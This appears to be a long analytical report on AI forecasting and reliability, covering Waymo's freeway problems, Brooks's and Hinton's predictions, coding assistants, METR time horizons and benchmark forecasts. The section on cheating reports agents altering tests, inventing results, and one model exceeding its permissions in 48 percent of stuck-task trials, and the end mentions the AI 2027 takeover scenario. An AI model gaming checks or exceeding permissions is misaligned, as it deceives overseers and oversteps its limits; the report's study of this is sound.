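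California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers were present in the construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them. There were no collisions or injuries, so injury statistics would not have included the problem even if they had covered freeways.

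A week later Waymo filed two recalls, each of which seems to cover its whole fleet. One concerns officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished the software update for it on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only fix was to keep the cars off freeways.

Federal investigators are also asking whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The freeway problem had also returned after Waymo's corrections in May. Both failures continued after Waymo tried to fix them, which suggests that each involved many related situations rather than a single fault.

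Waymo looks dependable on the city streets where it operates, but not yet on freeways. A forecaster who treats "self-driving" as one milestone has to call this either a success or a failure, and either label would be misleading.

### How a sceptic's forecasts did

Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of predictions with specific dates on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many readers found him very pessimistic at the time.

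| Prediction | Brooks's date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020, but Brooks doesn't count it |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop wherever the passenger likes | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024, with reservations |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 13 to 15 areas in November 2026 |
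| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | Not before 2021 | Not yet |
| A major city bans human drivers from a large area | 2027 to 2031 | No sign of it |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |

Brooks predicted well how slowly new technology would spread. In 2019, when people took Musk to be promising a million robotaxis by the end of 2020, Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no truly autonomous Tesla taxis by then. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor enthusiastic about AI, also doubted the forecast and said he would eat the million cars if they appeared.

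His clearest miss was the driverless taxi that stops wherever you like. He predicted it would take at least 14 years, and it took about six. He admits that Waymo had a service which "looks and feels like this" eight years before his date, but he doesn't mark the prediction as wrong. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but aren't what everyone expected, and put the taxis there because remote staff sometimes help the cars.

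This scoring is generous. The 2018 prediction described a service that does what Uber and ordinary taxis do, and didn't mention remote staff. In 2019 Brooks set three tests for an autonomous taxi: it has no human safety driver, the public chooses the destination and pays, and it shares regular streets with ordinary cars. At the time he complained about people inside the vehicles. Waymo's service passes all three tests.

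In 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction to include services with remote operators. This put the prediction at little risk, since Waymo would have had to roughly quadruple its service areas in a year to prove him wrong. Under the same relaxed definition, the 2032 prediction has already failed.

Brooks also scores well because most of his predictions give only a date before which something won't happen, so no delay can make them wrong. A forecaster who wrote "not before 2100" beside every item would have scored almost perfectly for decades. Brooks nearly concedes this when he says he expects to mark two of his Mars predictions "not wrong" in the 2030s, even though he now thinks they were wildly optimistic.

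He is still a much better guide than Musk on cars, but his list doesn't show that pessimistic forecasts are safe to rely on. For the driving milestone that mattered most to passengers, doubling the time the builders forecast would have given a more accurate date than his prediction did.

In 2019 Brooks also argued that any machine with general human-level intelligence could drive a car, so such intelligence can't arrive before self-driving does. Since Urmson expected driverless cars to take another 30 to 50 years, Brooks concluded that human-level AI was at least that far away. The first step is reasonable, but the second confuses the date when a machine can drive with the date when most cars drive themselves. Laws, factories and the price of sensors can delay widespread use for decades.

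### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

In 2017, AI seemed to reach a milestone in radiology. Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford University trained a network on about 112,000 chest X-rays, and it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists on a test set.

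John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to find pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. The networks had partly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, this raised their scores on images from the training hospitals but didn't help elsewhere.

In 2025, US training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had about 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

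Even an AI system that read images perfectly would have left radiologists with plenty of other work, such as deciding which scans a patient needs, performing some procedures and discussing results with other doctors. Hinton's forecast combined a prediction about AI's ability to read images with a claim about the whole job. The prediction came true on some narrow tests, which made the claim about the job sound more likely than it was.

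AI has done better in radiology as an assistant. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues assigned about 80,000 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening with AI. The AI scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest, so a doctor still looked at every scan. The AI group had 44 percent fewer readings and no fewer detected cancers.

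### Coding assistants

GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, in 2021 and put it on general sale in 2022. In 2023 the company reported that users accepted nearly 30 percent of the suggestions. Copilot spread quickly because programmers could ignore the rest, whereas a taxi that took passengers to the right place only 30 percent of the time would have no customers.

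Programmers also have software that checks their code. When Brooks first tried ChatGPT, he asked it how to adapt some of his software to a new Apple chip. It gave him detailed instructions that used functions with plausible names that did not exist. The linker, a program that joins pieces of code together, rejected them immediately, so Brooks lost some time but the error did no other harm. By 2026 he credited coding assistants with real progress.

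The arithmetic of checking explains how such an unreliable tool can be useful. Suppose a suggestion is right with probability *p*, saves *s* seconds when it is right, and always takes *c* seconds to check. If the programmer misses a share *m* of the wrong suggestions and each miss costs *L* seconds, the average gain per suggestion is

*ps* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*mL*.

Suppose 30 percent of a tool's suggestions are correct, each correct one saves the programmer 60 seconds, and checking any suggestion takes 10 seconds. The programmer then gains an average of 8 seconds per suggestion if no errors get through. If one wrong suggestion in 1,000 gets through and takes an hour to repair, the average gain is still about 5.5 seconds. If one in 100 gets through, the programmer loses an average of about 17 seconds per suggestion. A tool can therefore ship with less than 90 percent of its suggestions correct,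 but the checks need to catch 99 to 99.9 percent of the wrong ones.

Some software errors also do far more damage than the loss of an hour's work. Karpathy distinguishes casual programming from production code, where a mistake can leak millions of people's personal details. A security hole may pass every test, so *m* and *L* can both be large. Coding assistants got an early start because much programming doesn't carry these risks, and they could begin there.

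### Failure cost and human checking

A person who supervises a self-driving car has to watch the road for the whole journey, so supervising takes as long as driving. People also supervise less well as the car improves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warns that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars wears down people's attention, and that many drivers trust the systems too much. A driver who misses an error may have only a second or two before a crash.

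Waymo's solution is to have people help only when a car requests it. This makes checking much cheaper, since one employee can look after many cars, but it works only if the car detects that it is in trouble and enough staff are available. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They were supposed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Brooks.

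Three products can't prove a general rule. Coding assistants had other advantages, such as being easy to distribute and not needing a regulator's approval. Having people check an AI's output also isn't enough to make a forecast come true. In radiology, Hinton's forecast failed because he predicted the end of radiologists' jobs, and radiologists are the people who do the checking.

AI helped radiologists, programmers and drivers well before it could replace them, and in all three fields the forecasts that missed badly were the ones that predicted replacement. A forecaster can ask early on who will catch the mistakes, how long each check will take and how much harm a missed mistake will do. If checks are quick and missed mistakes do little harm, the product can launch soon after the demo and improve while people use it. Otherwise its builders have to do most of the reliability work before they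 have many customers, as Waymo did.

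## Are today's AI agents becoming dependable as fast as they become capable?

The best measurements suggest they are not. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as web browsers and code editors, became much more accurate between early 2024 and mid-2026. But when researchers gave them the same task several times, they still often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. In roughly the year to February 2026, the length of software tasks that the best agents could complete 50% of the time grew about fifteenfold, while the length they could complete 80% of the time grew about fourfold.

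### Running each task five times

Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency score appeared earlier, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

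Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the request, made the agent's tools fail a fifth of the time, or changed details such as date formats. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its finished work, and used an AI judge to look for rule violations, such as issuing a refund without checking the customer's identity.

Most benchmarks report results from a single run, which doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 70 percent chance of success on each attempt. Over five attempts, it has a 99.8 percent chance of succeeding at least once, which is all a company needs to film a demo, but only a 17 percent chance of succeeding every time, which is what its customers need.

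| What the test measured | How newer models compare with older ones |
| --- | --- |
| Same result when the task is repeated | Little better, and still low |
| Coping with broken tools and changed formats | Most models already did well |
| Coping with a reworded request | Modestly better, with large differences between models |
| Confidence that matches the average success rate | Clearly better |
| More confidence in successes than in failures | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
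| Keeping to the rules | Clearly better |

The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers left rule-breaking out of the average because good scores on the other measures could hide a rare disaster. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most of their violations were minor. The most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

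The two results about confidence are easy to mix up. If the travel assistant gets 90 percent of its bookings right and reports 90 percent confidence in every one, its confidence matches its success rate. But that doesn't help a clerk decide which bookings to check. The assistant would have to report lower confidence in the bookings it got wrong, and on GAIA the newest models were no better at this than older ones.

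Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. The way consistency is scored may also explain part of the effect. A model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1, but a better model that solves it half the time gets 0. A model's consistency score can therefore drop because it has started to solve tasks it used to fail.

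Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers tried only one software set-up for each. The AI judge makes mistakes, and other researchers might reasonably combine the measures differently. The sample is also too small to establish high reliability. If an agent passed all 26 airline tasks, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 11 percent. OpenAI has since released the stronger GPT-6 Astra, so the study doesn't cover today's best agents.

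A more basic objection, which the paper also mentions, is that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately because a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. For consistency, this becomes true as the success rate approaches 100 percent. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its consistency score can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². At 99.9 percent success, the score has to be at least 0.996, so measuring it would add almost no information. At 70 percent, it could be anywhere from 0.16 to 1, so a buyer would still want it measured.

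The objection is weaker for the other measures. An agent could answer 99.9 percent of requests correctly in their original wording but do worse when customers reword them. Its success rate also doesn't limit the harm each failure does.

### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. Researchers can use it to compare agents with very different abilities.

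METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace an experienced employee for two hours. Each task also has to be a single piece of work, so solving 1,000 one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

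The table gives METR's estimates for three models that were among the strongest of their time.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 |

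tdo (2025) relayed the GPT-5 figures in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. If the estimates are right, agents' ability to do long tasks some of the time improved much faster than their ability to do them most of the time. These figures are some evidence against METR's expectation that horizons at different success rates will follow similar trends.

This evidence isn't strong, partly because METR (2026) enlarged the suite of tasks from 170 to 228 between the first model and the last. Even the larger suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. Shortly afterwards, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure were 5.3 hours, the 50 percent horizon would be about 5 times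 the 80 percent horizon in the table, a ratio no higher than GPT-5's. But results on individual tasks also show a gap between capability and dependability. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably.

By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The original 2025 estimate was seven months. The week is presumably a 50 percent horizon, METR's usual headline figure, which is the length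 of task a model completes about half the time.

The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

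### Work that a computer can't mark

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the reliability study, was not surprised but said much more work was needed to understand the gap.

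One likely reason is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. METR (2026) similarly called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up "on verifiable tasks".

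In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well coding agents do on the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results behind that average varied widely by kind of work. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

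Agents can complete far fewer tasks if they must succeed four times in five. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used benchmark scores to estimate METR's 80 percent horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. His estimate for the best models of September 2026 would have been 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

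Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for the 80 percent horizon looks too high. In most of METR's measurements, the 80 percent horizon is between a third and a tenth of the 50 percent horizon. If the 50 percent horizon is a 40-hour week and the same ratio holds, the 80 percent horizon would be 4 to 13 hours, which is still 20 to 65 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Some of the difference may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15 percent of real tasks are impossible or too vague to complete, an agent has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. The internal figures would then understate how well agents handle clear requests, but they would still be the right figures for a manager who wants to hand over work without screening it first.

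### From half the time to 99 percent

METR publishes time horizons only for 50 and 80 percent success rates, so its data can't directly show how long agents will take to go from succeeding at a job half the time to succeeding 99 percent of the time. Any estimate has to extend a curve beyond the data, and depends heavily on which curve you choose.

The simplest model of how success falls with task length comes from Ord (2025). *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Errors then compound by the minute instead of by the step. If *h* is the agent's 50 percent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), so *h* is like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares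 the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time.

If an agent's chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), its 99 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99 percent of the time, is *h*/69. An agent that completes one-week (40-hour) tasks half the time would therefore complete 35-minute tasks 99 percent of the time. For its successors to do one-week tasks that reliably, the 99 percent horizon has to grow 69-fold, which takes 6.1 doublings. That is 43 months if horizons double every seven months, and 22 months if they double every 3.6. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, adds 3.3 doublings, or another year at the faster pace.

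METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic, which has a second number, β, that controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50 percent horizon. The 99 percent horizon is therefore *h* × 99^(−1/β). The 80 percent horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β), so anyone can calculate β from METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons. It is about 1.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.8 for GPT-5 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The table uses a β of 0.6.

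| Success rate wanted | Doublings, constant failure rate | Months at 7 per doubling | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Doublings, log-logistic with β = 0.6 | Months at 3.6 per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.6 | 11 | 6 | 3.3 | 12 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 19 | 10 | 5.3 | 19 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 43 | 22 | 11.0 | 40 |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 66 | 34 | 16.6 | 60 |

The two curves differ most where there is no data. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one week, the 99 percent horizon is 68 seconds under the log-logistic curve and 35 minutes under Ord's model. By Ord's account, both curves fitted METR's 2025 results about equally well.

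The log-logistic curve is probably misleading for short tasks. It puts the 99 percent horizon at 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9 seconds for Opus 4.6, which would mean that agents have become worse at these tasks. The cause could be, for example, a few broken short tasks, which would make the fitted curve too flat.

Both lags also hold only if the 99 percent horizon doubles as fast as the 50 percent one. Over the year in METR's figures above, the 80 percent horizon doubled about twice, while the 50 percent horizon doubled almost four times. If the 99 percent horizon doubles only every six months, Ord's 6.1 doublings will take three years instead of 22 months.

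However, some doublings may be easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes people. For AI systems, a 30-minute task was hardly harder than a two-minute one, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For a 99 percent horizon that starts at 68 seconds, almost four of the 11 doublings fall within that easy stretch. The 40-month figure could therefore be too long.

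If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a reasonable working guess is that agents will take about two to three and a half years to go from 50 to 99 percent success on well-specified software tasks. This estimate doesn't apply to judgment tasks, for which METR has no comparable trend. It also doesn't predict when an agent will be good enough to sell, which depends on how easily people can check its work.

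### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Ord has since dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes a 2026 revision in which Ord concludes that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". A hazard rate is the chance that an agent that hasn't yet failed will fail in the next minute. By this account, an agent that has got through the first hour of a job is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

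The revision followed work that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's results. Its formula is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the scale. The hazard rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1. Zhao reports that one such analysis put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The lag from 50 to 99 percent is then 6.1/κ doublings, or 24 to 37 months at the current pace. This is longer than with a constant hazard rate because failures are concentrated near the start of a task, so shortening the task removes less of the risk.

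In the same analysis, κ was about 0.37 for people. The people in METR's original study completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. Extending their curve to 99 percent reliability gives a horizon of 0.06 seconds, but people do many longer tasks that reliably. If the extrapolation fails this badly for people, the exact figures it gives for AI deserve little weight.

Zhao's main criticism is that time-horizon curves can't show how risk changes within a task, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance, agents will complete 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks. The risk within each task is constant, but the first hour looks dangerous and the second fairly safe because almost all the two-hour tasks that agents complete are easy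 ones. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks whose failure risk stays constant, falls or rises as the agent works. Collecting more tasks wouldn't help distinguish these three explanations, since they all predict the same curve. The result applies to the curves implied by METR's recent figures.

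If failures were pure luck at a constant rate, the task length at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time would be a quarter of the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. In another analysis, an agent's runs on a given task all had the same result 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent expected from luck alone. Much of an agent's unreliability therefore comes from tasks that it nearly always fails, which users can learn to avoid.

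An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses used repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks, and found that the risk of failure rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But the correction still assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs at the shorter length, but in only 573 of 800 at the longer one.

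The first 24 steps were identical in both versions, so the longer task made the same work harder. Most of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the request. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96.

Arithmetic on small models is very different from a week of software engineering, but the result has a practical use. If length itself makes each step harder, a company can improve reliability by dividing a long job into short ones and giving the agent only the information it needs for each. If risk depends only on the total amount of work, dividing the job helps only when a person or program checks the pieces. Developers can find out which is true of their agent by recording whether it is still on track at fixed points, not just whether it finishes.

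### Cheating as a kind of failure

An agent that can't complete a task may admit it, or it may cheat, for example by altering the test meant to check its work. If a travel assistant reports that it found no seats, the customer can make other plans, but an invented booking reference leaves the customer stranded at the airport.

Results from two successive OpenAI models suggest that developers can change how agents behave when they are stuck. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI designed the test after this had happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, exceeded its permissions in 48 percent of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did. Capabilities also improved between the two models, but Rabanser and colleagues found no such change in consistency over two years of much larger gains in accuracy.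 They found the clearest improvements in calibration and rule-keeping, which they think developers probably trained for deliberately.

Developers can partly choose how reliable an agent is, at least for behavior they can define and test. It is less certain how far their control extends, because a model that behaves well in familiar kinds of tests may not do so in a new situation.

Training against cheating also requires a way to detect it. If a grader rewards work that only looks finished, the model will learn to produce more of it. Such work is easiest to catch in programming, where another program can often check the result, and hardest to catch in the judgment tasks where agents are already weakest.

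## Have AI capabilities arrived later than forecast, or earlier?

Since about 2021, AI capabilities have mostly arrived earlier than forecast, at least on the questions that neutral forecasters have answered. Some mathematical milestones came about twenty years before AI researchers expected them. But the founders of AI research in the 1950s and 1960s were far too optimistic, as were companies that promised general-purpose assistants for 2025.

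### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 in which AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks, whether or not anyone used it for them.

The dates forecast in the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), were fairly accurate. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that the surveyed researchers had expected nine narrow tasks to be possible by early 2023, and that ten were. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.21. This is a little better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent every time. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come sooner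 by the same factor (0.29), so their dates were not badly biased in either direction.

The 2023 survey was far less accurate on mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers, with about 250 estimates for each task. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal within 22 years, by about 2045. The equivalent forecast for solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each), was 27 years. AI had done both by the end of 2026. The delay ratios (time taken divided by time forecast) are 0.14 and 0.11, compared with 1.6 for Sergey Brin's promise of self-driving cars.

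These were the two most distant dates forecast for the survey's 39 tasks, so these two tasks had the most room to arrive early. Other tasks could still arrive later than forecast. For example, the researchers expected robots to be able to wire a new house 17 years after the survey.

The survey respondents' answers about AI in general also depended heavily on the wording. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked the same about every occupation, they gave 2116. The first date had barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release. Forecasts this unstable are a poor basis for judging whether progress is ahead of schedule.

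### Benchmark contests

Benchmark scores are a better test of forecasts because the results are hard to dispute. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned forecasts for the MATH benchmark, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best model to get 12.7 percent right by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Google's Minerva model got about 50 percent.

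Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much better. The best MATH score, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. The best score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, fell at the 66th. The MATH result means Steinhardt expected slightly too much progress on that benchmark, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats 2023 as another underestimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was also well calibrated, while forecasters on another site, Hypermind, again expected too little progress.

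The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known when it was written. Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI results that occurred.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
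| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One burst of progress in language models would affect all four questions, so missing all four is closer to one big miss than to four independent ones.

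The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the two groups had forecast $4.50 and $3.50. These questions were about building equipment and running it cheaply at scale, so they resemble deployment milestones much more than test scores.

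By 2025 some forecasters were no longer underestimating progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts 421 people gave in a survey around the start of the year with what had happened by the end of it.

| Measure | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
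| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The organisers recruited these forecasters mainly through posts on X and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in a year, when many had assumed it would double or triple.

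### Time horizons in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of METR's time horizons have missed in both directions within a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had thought the 50 percent horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate.

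On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast how long AI models' 50 percent horizons would be by December. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, and gave one-in-five chances to both less than about 15 hours and more than about 40.

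Within weeks of the forecast, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra also reasoned that long projects are easier to divide than short ones, because several people can share a month's work but not an hour of hunting for one bug. If AI managers could split big projects among AI workers, agents might quickly go from tasks of a week or two to projects of almost any length. Cotra doubted this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

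By November the 50 percent horizon was about 40 hours, or one working week. That is the top of Cotra's original January range and less than half the revised February guess. The comparison is rough because METR had added new tasks by then, but the January forecast may have been closer.

A panel of experts was similarly surprised that spring. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. In an earlier survey, the panel's median expert had expected AI to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Forecasting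 Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the earlier survey closed, although only on one quarter's problems.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates twice

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario describing how AI could take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later.

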